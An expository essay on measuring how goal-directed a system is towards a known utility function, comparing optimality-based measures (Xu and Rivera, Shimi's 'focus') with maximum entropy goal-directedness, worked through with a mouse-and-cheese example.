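# Measuring how goal-directed a system is towards a known utility function, and why the measure must cover every level of competence

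## What it means to say that a system pursues a goal

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts to bring about a particular outcome. Philosophers treat it as a central part of agency. On the standard theory, an agent is something capable of intentional action, meaning action explained by mental states such as goals. The AI paper *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and uses a mouse as an example to explain it.

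A mouse starts at the centre of a small grid. A block of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right, and gets the cheese only if it moves towards it. A mouse that gets the cheese every time looks goal-directed. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time also looks goal-directed, though perhaps less so, or perhaps equally so but less skilled. How strongly do its moves show that it is trying to get the cheese?

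Interest in measuring goal-directedness comes mostly from people thinking about AI systems. Developers are trying to make these systems more agentic, and MacDermott and colleagues cite a range of work on the harms that agentic systems could cause, from harm to single users up to catastrophe. A measure would help companies and researchers track how goal-directed their systems are becoming. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, add that a system can pursue an unintended goal only if it behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way, so it makes sense to check for that first. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious developer could use a measure to train a system to score highly. They think this adds little risk, since such a developer can already train a system towards a harmful goal directly.

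### Ascribing a goal in order to predict

MacDermott and colleagues take their account of goals from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance reasons from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the thing works as its makers intended, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs.

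This is easy to apply to the mouse. The mouse can see the cheese on the left, so it believes the cheese is there. Mice want food, so the observer can predict that it will go left without knowing anything about the nerves and muscles of mice.

Dennett holds that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity by attributing them to it. One objection is that this definition includes everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replies that this attribution gives us no predictive power we lacked before, because we already knew that the lectern would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing a goal to a system is therefore justified only when it improves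 on the predictions we could make without it.

This makes goal ascription depend on something an observer can check. Dennett argues that an observer is free to adopt the stance, but that whether it succeeds is a matter of fact (though *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively). This view also allows goal-directedness to come in degrees, which *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates with three cases taken from Dennett. A falling stone might "want" to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain the shape of its path, and Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is the most goal-directed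 of the three, because a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is one short sentence.

Dennett also points out in his essay that the intentional stance seldom singles out one action. In a typical chess position the rules allow many moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are sensible. Knowing that a player wants to win therefore narrows the options sharply but doesn't settle which move comes next, so the natural forecast spreads most of the probability over the sensible moves.

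Dennett starts from perfect rationality and revises downward as the case requires, but in this essay he puts off the hard questions about how to interpret irrational behaviour. Those questions are hard to avoid with a mouse that goes wrong one time in five, because a forecast that it will always go to the cheese is wrong just as often. Anyone testing the hypothesis that the mouse is pursuing the cheese has to say what that hypothesis predicts for a mouse that sometimes errs.

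### Finding a goal and measuring its pursuit

Someone who has watched the mouse for a while may want to know what goal it is pursuing. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and an algorithm learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the reverse problem, in which an observer sees the behaviour, assumes that it is optimal, and tries to recover the reward function behind it.

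Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. One that gives every outcome the same value fits all behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other. Ng and Russell proposed preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour scores as far above its alternatives as possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a result by Amin and Singh on when experiments can, in principle, identify the goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design new environments, and the agent must maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to each new environment. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

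Suppose an observer hypothesises that two mice are both after cheese. One moves towards the cheese 80% of the time and the other 55% of the time. Cheese may well be the best single guess about each mouse's goal, but the hypothesis is very useful for predicting the first mouse's next move and nearly worthless for predicting the second's. A method that only names a goal misses this difference. Orseau and colleagues similarly argue that inferring a system's intentions from its actions does not tell us whether to regard it as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish *which* goal a system is optimising from *to what extent* we can see it as optimising a goal.

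### The mouse in numbers

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation that the system can observe. The mouse can observe two situations, cheese on the left and cheese on the right, and in each it can go left or right. The 80% mouse's policy is to go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 when the cheese is on the left, and the reverse when the cheese is on the right.

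A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the number is higher for outcomes that a system pursuing it would prefer. MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. These numbers are the observer's hypothesis about the mouse, and nobody has read them off the animal. Expected utility is the average utility that a policy obtains in a given environment. For the 80% mouse it is

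0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

More generally, a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, whichever side it is on, has expected utility 2*p* − 1. When *p* is 0.8, the expected utility is 0.6, but MacDermott and colleagues mistakenly give it as 0.8 in their worked example. The attainable expected utilities are all the values from −1, the worst any mouse can do here, to 1, the best.

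The uniform policy picks every action with equal probability, whatever the system observes. It is the chance baseline, which is what an observer would predict if they knew only which actions were available to the mouse. The policy's expected utility is 0. This baseline is cruder than the one in Dennett's lectern story, which included everything we already knew about lecterns.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy's actions are, given what the system observes. For one decision, it is the negative of the sum of each action's probability times the logarithm of that probability. The policy's entropy is the average of this value over the situations the system may face. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The 80% mouse's entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or about 0.50 nats. The table compares a few policies.

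| What the mouse does | Expected utility | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Goes either way with equal probability | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left, wherever the cheese is | 0 | 0 |
| Goes towards it 20% of the time | −0.6 | 0.50 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | −1 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, just as the random mouse does, but its moves are completely predictable. Many different policies can have the same expected utility and still differ in entropy. Entropy here is measured given what the system observes. A mouse that always goes to the cheese will go left on about half of all trials, so a spectator who cannot see the cheese will find it quite unpredictable. Its entropy is still zero, because the move is certain once the position of the cheese is known.

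To judge how well a hypothesis predicts behaviour, we need a way to score forecasts. MacDermott and colleagues use the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0, for an event that the forecaster called certain, and worse forecasts score further below zero. Suppose a forecaster says that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is ln 0.8, about −0.22, if it does, and ln 0.2, about −1.61, if it does not. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the average score is about −0.50. Someone who forecasts 50–50 scores ln 0.5, about −0.69, every time. MEG builds on differences like the one between these two averages, which is about 0.19 nats.

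Overconfidence lowers the score sharply on this scale. A forecaster who assigns 99% probability to the cheese will average about −0.93 on the same mouse, well below the 50–50 forecaster, and one who assigns 100% will score minus infinity at the first mistake. The forecaster who states the true probability gets the best average.

Logarithms are convenient here because adding them corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Suppose the mouse makes ten moves, eight of them towards the cheese. The 0.8 forecast gives that exact sequence a probability of about 0.0067, and the 50–50 forecast about 0.00098, so the sequence is nearly seven times as likely under the 0.8 forecast. The logarithm of that ratio is about 1.93, which is ten times the gap per move.

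### The mouse as a diagram, and over many steps

For more complicated settings than the mouse's, MacDermott and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, a graph of cause and effect that marks which variables are decisions and which are utilities. The mouse's diagram has nodes for the cheese's position, the mouse's move, the outcome (whether the mouse gets the cheese), and the utility. An arrow runs from the position to the move because the mouse sees the cheese before it decides. Arrows also run from the position and the move to the outcome, and from the outcome to the utility.

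In an ordinary causal model, every variable has a probability distribution, including the mouse's move. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains what changes when we mark a variable as a decision. The model still gives probabilities for everything else but leaves that variable open, so we can put in any policy and calculate the expected utility. The paper also says that a plain causal graph can represent Dennett's physical stance and an influence diagram his intentional stance. MacDermott and colleagues move from the first kind of graph to the second to express the guess that the mouse wants something. They keep the causal facts, treat the move as a choice, and add a utility node that depends on the cheese.

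Most behaviour that people care about takes more than one move. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a step-by-step decision problem in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. For example, suppose the mouse is in a long corridor and can see both its own square and the square with the cheese. At each step it tries to go left or right, and it may slip. Its chance of landing on a given square depends on its current square and the direction it chooses, but not on how it got there. Utilities, entropies and log-probabilities add up over the steps, so a mouse that chooses at random twice has an entropy of 1.39 nats, double that of one random choice. MacDermott and colleagues also describe a mouse that can smell which direction the cheese is in but doesn't know its own position or that of the cheese. This problem is partially observable, and the policy can use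 only the smell.

The literature offers three standards to compare the 80% mouse with. Xu and Rivera use the optimum. They call a policy goal-directed to the extent that we can model it well as near-optimal for many reward functions. MacDermott and colleagues use every level of competence. They work out what a mouse pursuing the cheese would do at each attainable expected utility, then measure how much better the best of these predictions fits the mouse's behaviour than the uniform policy does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how willing a system is to use the abilities it has, so a clumsy mouse doing its best could be fully goal-directed.

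## The view that a goal-directed system must act optimally

If a mouse is trying to get the cheese, the simplest prediction is that it will always make the best move available. On this view, pursuing a goal means following the optimal policy, and we judge a system by whether, or how closely, its behaviour matches that policy.

### The case for the optimum

An observer who knows the utility function and the environment can calculate the best action in every situation without knowing anything else about the system. To predict mistakes, the observer would also have to decide how often the mouse goes wrong and in which situations, which they can't work out from the utility function.

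The standard of optimal action is easy to apply even to systems that nobody understands well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares a language model's moves with an optimal policy in 300 small grid worlds, some open and some close to mazes. A standard shortest-path algorithm computes the optimal policy from the map, so the comparison requires no guess about how language models go wrong.

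Requiring optimal behaviour also stops an observer from inventing errors to explain away failure. Without that requirement, if a mouse walks away from the cheese every time, the observer can still insist that it wants the cheese and confuses left with right. This is the lectern problem again, since with enough freedom to choose the errors, we can fit any behaviour to any goal. In an environment with ten states and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) policies that always take the same action in the same state. If every state has a single best action, only one of those policies is optimal, and a system is very unlikely to hit on it by accident.

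The optimality standard is strict only if the utility function is fixed in advance. If the observer can choose it after watching the system, any policy can be made optimal by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the system did in each state and 0 to everything else. Xu and Rivera don't assume a known utility function, so they need some other way to ensure that the standard excludes some policies.

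### Counting the goals that a policy is optimal for

Their answer is to ask how many reward functions a policy is optimal for, rather than whether there is one. They compare two ways of generating a policy at random. In uniform policy sampling, we pick an action at random for each state. In uniform reward sampling, we pick a random reward between −1 and 1 for each state or transition, and then find a policy that collects as much of this reward as possible. The goal-directedness *G* of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under the two methods:

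*G*(π) = P(π | optimal for random rewards) / P(π | random actions).

The mouse has four deterministic policies: always go towards the cheese, always go away from it, always go left, and always go right. Choosing actions at random produces each with probability 1/4. Suppose the rewards for getting the cheese and missing it are also random. Half the time, getting the cheese has the higher reward and going towards it is optimal, and the other half, going away is optimal. Always going left is optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal, which has probability zero. So *G* is 0.5/0.25 = 2 for the mouse that always goes towards the cheese and 0 for the mouse that always goes left.

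The mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 2. *G* measures whether a policy looks like the pursuit of something, rather than how strongly a system pursues one known utility function, but it is still based on the idea that pursuit means optimal behaviour. The 80% mouse has no score because the basic definition covers only policies without randomness.

Larger environments have too many reward functions to go through, and a tiny change in one reward can change which policy is optimal. Xu and Rivera therefore estimate *G* indirectly. They generate equal numbers of policies by both methods and train a classifier, a program that estimates which method produced a given policy. If the classifier gives probability *p* to the reward-based method, Bayes' rule gives *G* = *p*/(1 − *p*). A policy rated equally likely to come from either method, with *p* = 0.5, has *G* = 1, and one with *p* = 0.8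 has *G* = 4.

A third method places rewards on only some states or transitions. It is meant to favour simple goals over convoluted ones, since a goal that concerns only a few states or transitions takes less to specify than one that assigns a value to all of them.

### What Xu and Rivera found

The clearest results come from small artificial environments with ten states and four actions, where each action always has the same result in a given state and the system can always stay where it is. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 of these environments, computed optimal policies for half of them, and assigned random policies to the other half. The most useful feature for distinguishing optimal from random policies was whether a policy stayed in some state forever. The next most useful was how many other states the policy could reach directly from the states it visited. Optimal policies stayed in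 one state less often and could directly reach more states, which fits earlier work by Turner and colleagues on why optimal policies tend to seek power.

This is some evidence that *G* detects a real difference, but the difference depends heavily on the environment. Xu and Rivera made the transition probabilities random, drew 10,000 reward functions and found an optimal policy for each. These policies were spread almost evenly over all the possible ones, and none appeared more than three times. Ten thousand draws is a coarse test when there may be a million policies, but if optimal policies do look like random ones, a classifier will have little basis for telling them apart.

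Xu and Rivera's second setting was Taxi, a standard test problem with 500 states and six actions, in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and deliver them to their destination. They considered it impractical to find exact optima for their many reward functions, so they trained policies on random rewards and used the results as stand-ins for near-optimal policies. The classifier learned to tell policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones, but it is doubtful that it learned to recognise goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the actions in competent taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. They expected the classifier's ratings to fall, but the ratings stayed about the same. They count this as negative evidence and call their tests of generalisation in Taxi inconclusive.

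*Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, an earlier post from the same project, reported the expected results on a similar set of tests. It also found that ratings began to decline for taxi agents trained for more than about 10,000 episodes, while the classifier's example agents had trained for only 1,000. This is a bad sign for a measure of goal-directedness, because extra training on a task shouldn't make an agent look less goal-directed towards it.

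In the third experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others feedback on a single random token in each text. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activations, then tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. The classifier correctly ranked these models by how sparse their feedback was, from one token (the sparsest) to ten tokens to all tokens. This shows that the training signal leaves a detectable trace, but not that any of these models acts optimally for some reward function, or that the models trained on sparse feedback are more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera call the work preliminary and note that outside toy examples there is no agreed answer to check a classifier against.

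They also see a problem with requiring optimality. Real agents, they write, will never be exactly optimal for any non-trivial reward function, and a policy that is almost optimal for many reward functions should still count as goal-directed. They propose setting a tolerance ε between 0 and 1 and accepting policies whose expected reward is within ε of the best. Their method uses an ε-greedy policy, which acts at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the best action.

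Allowing for mistakes is sensible, but it requires a theory of error, such as "takes the best action, with occasional random slips", which the reward function doesn't imply. This gives up the main attraction of the optimum, which needs no such theory. The tolerance for mistakes also needs a limit, since a loose enough one accepts every policy.

### AlphaGo and the mouse that errs

Adam Shimi's *Focus* (2020) gives the best-known example against tying goals to success. Shimi accepts Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps us predict it, but rejects the common further assumption that we must predict the system will achieve its goal. AlphaGo usually wins at Go, so it seems natural to say that it is trying to win. If it played AlphaZero, a stronger program, and lost every game, it would still be choosing its moves in the same way, and it would be odd to say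 that it had stopped trying to win. Similarly, Shimi says that a person who is bad at Go usually loses but doesn't seem any less goal-directed than a strong player.

He uses the example against the prediction of success, which isn't quite the same as the prediction of optimal play, but it works against both. If the rules don't allow draws, one of the two colours has a winning strategy, so a perfect player would win every game it played with that colour. A program that consistently loses with both colours therefore can't be playing optimally. If only optimal players count as trying to win, then neither AlphaGo nor any human who has played the game was trying to win.

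Shimi concedes that when someone plays badly enough, it is debatable whether they are trying to win at all, so some minimum competence may be necessary for pursuing a goal. Competence may then be evidence of pursuit, or even a condition for it, without being the same thing.

The mouse shows what goes wrong in numbers. Suppose that "this mouse is pursuing the cheese" predicts only optimal moves. The hypothesis then gives probability 1 to a move towards the cheese and 0 to a move away from it, so its average score for the 80% mouse is

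0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−∞) = −∞.

The forecast that the mouse moves at random scores −0.69. We would therefore have to conclude that moving at random describes this mouse better than being after the cheese, even though it gets the cheese four times out of five.

Even a mouse that goes towards the cheese 99.9% of the time has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a thousand moves, and a single mistake refutes the hypothesis that it acts optimally. A mouse that moves at random also scores minus infinity under the optimal forecast, so the score can't separate it from the 80% mouse or the 99.9% mouse. If the observer fell back on the random forecast whenever the optimal one failed, the perfect mouse would show an improvement of 0.69 nats over chance and every other mouse would show none. The measure would then not distinguish between levels of competence short of perfection, where almost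 all real behaviour lies.

Scoring a system by the fraction of its moves that are optimal, instead of requiring all of them to be, gives a usable number (0.8 for a mouse that moves optimally 80% of the time), but it mostly measures competence. It ranks a novice who is trying hard to win below an expert who is barely paying attention, as long as the expert still finds better moves. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* makes a related objection, that defining goal-directedness by reference to an optimal model is a problem when the system isn't capable of achieving the goal. A model with five parameters can't represent what a model with a billion can, however we train it. And in a game such as full-size Go, nobody knows the optimal policy, so we couldn't compute the score.

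### Adding the half-trained agents

Shimi's own remedy is a measure of focus, his term for how much a system is trying to accomplish a given goal. It replaces the single optimal policy with a large set of policies, including bad ones, all produced by training on the goal.

1. Take the goal to be a set of states, and give a reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning on this reward could produce, including those from the middle of training.
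3. Choose a distance between policies. If they involve no randomness, this can be the number of states in which they act differently.
4. Make the system's focus inversely proportional to its distance from the set.

The idea is that a policy trained on a reward aims at that reward, even if training stopped early. AlphaGo would then be in the set of such policies, or close to it, because a half-trained AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, plays to win but does so imperfectly.

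The problem is in the second step, where Shimi at first allows reinforcement learning to start from any policy and use any amount of training, including none. We can therefore take any policy we want to test as the starting point, train it for zero steps, and get it back unchanged. This puts every policy in the set, so every system has maximal focus on every goal.

The algorithm therefore needs a minimum amount of training, and Shimi suggests continuing until it has updated its estimate for every state, or for every action in every state, at least once. The mouse shows how hard it is to set this minimum. Suppose it learns by keeping a table of the estimated value of each move in each situation, starting at zero, and goes left when two moves look equally good. Suppose also that it has tried going left once in each situation and has never tried going right. It has then updated an estimate in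 both situations, which satisfies the weaker version of the rule. With the cheese on the left, it got a reward of 1, so it will go left again. With the cheese on the right, it got 0, so the two moves still look equally good and it goes left there too. The weaker version therefore allows the always-left mouse, which ignores the cheese and does no better than chance. If the mouse must try both moves in both situations, it learns the reward for every move, and the only policy it can produce by following its table is the optimal one. The stronger version therefore brings back the standard of optimality that focus was supposed to replace.

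Joe Collman, who was studying goal-directedness with Shimi, made much the same point about Go in the comments. Requiring a player to have visited every position is too strict, because only an extremely capable player would meet that condition. Requiring only that the player's estimate for every position has changed at some point is too weak, because a program that generalises can change its estimates for positions it has never seen. Collman didn't see a good general condition. Shimi replied that he was no longer convinced by his own condition and had no decent alternative yet.

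The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, drafting a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that we shouldn't require full competence before calling a system goal-directed, but he had doubts about using reinforcement learning to define the set. He regards generalising to new situations as a key feature of goal-directedness, and the policies that reinforcement learning produced at the time were bad at it. SARSA, the algorithm Shimi had suggested as an example, doesn't generalise at all in its basic form, because it stores a separate value for each action in each state, and learning about one state doesn't change the values for others.

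Giving the algorithm enough training to visit every state creates a different problem, which Shah illustrated with an example. Suppose he wants to eat sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit, which turns out to be bitter. Trying it was a reasonable way to pursue the goal. But a policy that had already visited every state would know the fruit was bitter and not eat it, so this measure counts his bite against him. Shimi agreed with the example and acknowledged that he had missed this consequence. He added that someone who rarely made such mistakes could still have high focus.

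Shimi also hoped that including every reinforcement learning method, not just SARSA, would bring in some that generalise. Shah replied that "every method" includes absurd ones, such as an algorithm that outputs one fixed policy whenever the goal is sweet things and otherwise learns normally. It would be hard to find a definition that excludes such algorithms, and including them would make any policy count as goal-directed again. Shimi agreed that this was the main difficulty and said that reinforcement learning might not be the right tool. He still thought there was some way to compute focus instead of competence, though he didn't know it yet.

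I think Shah's objection is more serious than Collman's. A cleverly chosen amount of training might solve Collman's problem. Shah's would remain even then, because it concerns which training processes count as genuine attempts to learn the goal, and that is close to the question the measure was meant to answer.

Focus also fails to account for how easy a goal is. If the goal is the set of all states, every policy achieves it and every system is maximally focused on it. More generally, adding states to a goal never lowers a system's focus. Collman gave the example of a system that only ever fetches bananas, which would have to count as fully focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess". In response, Shimi suggested weighting focus in inverse proportion to the size of the goal, so that focus on a goal with many states counts for less.

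*Toying With Goal-Directedness*, by Shimi, Collman and colleagues, describes the post's series as a place for "not fully polished posts" giving individual authors' ideas, so it would be unfair to treat any of this as the failure of a finished theory. Another commenter, xuan, pointed to work that models weak agents as planners with a limited search budget, which is a different way to fill the set.

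A measure needs a set of predictions that covers weak agents without covering every policy. The set should include a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time and exclude one that always goes left. Focus defines its set by how a policy could have come about, which excludes almost nothing, because some training process could have produced almost any policy. MacDermott and colleagues define theirs by how much utility a policy obtains. For each level of utility, their set contains the most random policy that obtains it.

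## The maximum-entropy view: a prediction for every level of competence

MacDermott and colleagues build their set of predictions in three steps, then score a system by the prediction that best matches its behaviour.

### One policy for each attainable utility

The first step is to find the set of attainable expected utilities, which MacDermott and colleagues write as att(*U*). For the mouse, this set contains every number from −1 to 1. In any Markov decision process, it is an unbroken interval from the worst value to the best, because gradually turning the worst policy into the best one changes the expected utility continuously.

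The environment sets the ends of the interval. If the floor is slippery and one time in ten the mouse slides to the side it didn't choose, then att(*U*) runs only from −0.8 to 0.8.

The second step is to choose one policy for each number *u* in att(*U*). The mouse's policy consists of two numbers, the probability that it goes left when the cheese is on the left and the probability that it goes right when the cheese is on the right. Its expected utility is the sum of these two numbers minus 1, so any pair that adds up to 1.6 gives an expected utility of 0.6. One such mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time on both sides. Another always goes towards the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. The first mouse's policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the second's has 0.34.

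MacDermott and colleagues choose the policy with the highest entropy among all those with expected utility *u*. When *u* is 0.6, the mouse following this policy does equally well on both sides. Their choice is based on the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe it as choosing the "least committed" probability distribution that fits what we know. Under the hypothesis, we know only that the mouse pursues the cheese with a certain degree of success. We have no reason to expect it to do better on the left, so an observer who forecast 100% on one side and 60% on the other would be adding an assumption.

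A second argument for the maximum-entropy forecast is that it has the best guaranteed score, as Ziebart and colleagues prove. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain this kind of result as a game against an adversary, who may choose any true distribution that fits what the forecaster knows. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the mouse's expected utility is 0.6. A forecast of 80% on both sides scores −0.50 on average whichever mouse the adversary picks, because every such mouse makes the correct move in 80% of trials. A forecaster who guesses that the mouse is better on the left might forecast 90% there and 70% on the right. If the mouse is in fact perfect on the left and 60% accurate on the right, the score improves to −0.40. If the accuracies are reversed, the score drops to −0.67.

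The third step is to collect the chosen policies for all values of *u* into one set, which MacDermott and colleagues call the maximum entropy policy set for *U*. For the mouse, this set contains every policy of the form "go towards the cheese with probability *q*, whichever side it is on", with *q* anywhere from 0 to 1.

Every possible mouse can be pictured as a point in a square, where the horizontal position is its accuracy when the cheese is on the left and the vertical position is its accuracy when the cheese is on the right. The maximum-entropy policies form the diagonal from the bottom left corner, where the mouse always avoids the cheese, to the top right corner, where it always gets it. The uniform policy is in the middle. The mouse that always goes left is at the bottom right corner, as far from the diagonal as possible. The diagonal includes mice of every level of skill but leaves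 out nearly all of the square. Shimi's set of trained policies, by contrast, might fill the square.

### The score

Write *M*(*U*) for the maximum entropy policy set. The maximum entropy goal-directedness of a policy π with respect to *U* is

MEG(π, *U*) = max over μ in *M*(*U*) of E_π[ Σ ( ln μ(*d* | *o*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

*d* is the action the system takes at a decision, *o* is what it observes before acting, and *n* is the number of actions it can choose from. The sum runs over all the system's decisions. E_π is the average over what happens when the system acts, so π determines how often each action occurs, and μ is used only to predict those actions.

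We use a maximum-entropy policy μ to forecast the system's actions. For each action the system chooses, we take the logarithm of the probability that μ assigns to it and subtract the logarithm of the probability that the uniform policy assigns to it. We add up these differences and average the total over the situations the system meets. We repeat this for every other policy in the set and keep the highest result.

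A forecaster could often predict better with a policy outside *M*(*U*). The forecast that the always-left mouse will go left is always right and beats chance by 0.69 nats, but it doesn't depend on where the cheese is. A policy in *M*(*U*) that goes towards the cheese with probability *q* assigns probability *q* to this mouse's move on the half of trials where the cheese is on the left, and 1 − *q* on the other half. The best choice is *q* = 0.5, which is the uniform policy. Knowing where the cheese is therefore doesn't help to predict the always-left mouse, and its MEG is 0.

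### Scoring the 80% mouse

For a single decision, the maximum-entropy policies have a simple formula. The probability of each action is proportional to

exp(β × the expected utility of that action in that situation).

This is a Boltzmann policy. Its rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly it favours better actions.

The exponential form follows from maximising entropy while holding expected utility fixed. Moving a little probability from a worse action to a better one raises the expected utility, but it lowers the entropy if the better action is already the more likely. If the entropy lost per unit of utility gained were smaller in one situation than in another, we could gain utility in the first and give up the same amount in the second. The expected utility would stay the same and the entropy would rise, so the original policy can't have had the maximum entropy. At the maximum, the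 entropy lost per unit of utility must therefore be the same everywhere, and β is that quantity. Each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds in favour of an action by the same factor, exp(β).

When β is ln 2, about 0.69, each extra unit of utility doubles the odds. Getting the cheese is worth 2 units more than missing it, so the odds of going towards it are 4 to 1, or 80%. This policy best predicts the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If the cheese on the left were twice as large, worth +2 if the mouse gets it and −2 if not, the same β would give odds of 16 to 1 of going left, or about 94%. The model therefore predicts fewer mistakes when mistakes lose more utility.

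A forecast that states the true probability has the best average score, so the 80% mouse's MEG comes from the policy with β = ln 2. That policy averages −0.50 and the uniform policy −0.69, which gives

−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues get the same answer. They give the mouse's expected utility as 0.8 when it should be 0.6, but this error doesn't affect the answer because their value of β, ln 2, is correct.

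The same calculation gives the scores of other mice.

| What the mouse does | Best-fitting β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 90% of the time | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Goes towards it 55% of the time | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Goes either way with equal probability | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left, wherever the cheese is | 0 | 0 |
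| Goes towards it 20% of the time | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | −∞ | 0.69 |

The perfect mouse scores far above the 90% mouse, even though the two behave differently on only one trial in ten. The lopsided mouse, which is perfect on the left and 60% accurate on the right, would score 0.19, the same as the 80% mouse, because the two have the same expected utility.

The 80% mouse's MEG of 0.19 seems small because it is the score for one move, but the evidence it measures adds up over many moves. After a hundred typical moves, the record is more than 200 million times as likely under the fitted policy as under random movement. For the 55% mouse, the ratio after the same number of typical moves is only about 1.7.

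Someone who has only recordings of a system, and doesn't know its policy, can replace the average over π with an average over the recorded moves. This estimate of MEG is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the recordings accumulate. MacDermott and colleagues also call it unbiased, but in small samples it is too high on average, because the observer chooses the best-fitting policy after seeing the moves. For example, a mouse that moves at random has a true score of 0. Half the time, its first two moves will be both towards the cheese or both away from it, and a policy at one end of the set will fit them perfectly and score 0.69. Otherwise the estimate is 0, so the average is about 0.35. After a hundred moves the average excess is about 0.005 nats, which is still as large as the 55% mouse's true score.

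### Ziebart's method and the problem of scale

Maximum-entropy policies entered this field through inverse reinforcement learning. Ziebart and colleagues developed a method called maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

1. Choose some features of what happens, such as the distance travelled or the time spent in each place.
2. Measure the average value of each feature in the demonstrator's behaviour.
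3. Among all policies that produce the same averages, find the one with the highest entropy.
4. This policy has an exponential form with one weight for each feature. Take the weighted sum of the features as the demonstrator's utility function.

The third step addresses the difficulty that made the optimal standard fail. Ziebart and colleagues point out that usually no optimal policy reproduces an imperfect demonstrator's averages, but many random policies do, and they use the principle of maximum entropy to choose one. Gleave and Toyer explain that the model treats the demonstrator's lapses as random mistakes, so it never assigns zero probability to a set of demonstrations.

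Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller designed to hover optimally, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. An earlier method, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrated flights optimal, learned poorly from these recordings because no cost function had an optimal flight that matched the demonstrated features. The maximum-entropy method recovered a cost function whose optimal controller performed the original task at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. The test favoured the method because the demonstrator's mistakes really were random noise, but it still shows that a method that allows for mistakes can recover a useful cost function when one that assumes optimality fails.

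"Causal" entropy is the entropy we have been using for policies, measured given what the system observes. Gleave and Toyer explain why this matters in environments that involve chance. Suppose the mouse can enter one of two tunnels. The first always leads to the same place, and the second leads to one of two other places with equal probability. The mouse has no reason to prefer any of the three places. If we made the whole course of events as random as possible, the mouse would enter the second tunnel two thirds of the time, only because its outcome is uncertain. If we maximise causal entropy instead, the second tunnel's randomness doesn't count, and the mouse enters each tunnel half the time.

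In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called this the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers are still extending it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to models of very large populations and justifies the choice of policy as the "least biased explanation" of the data.

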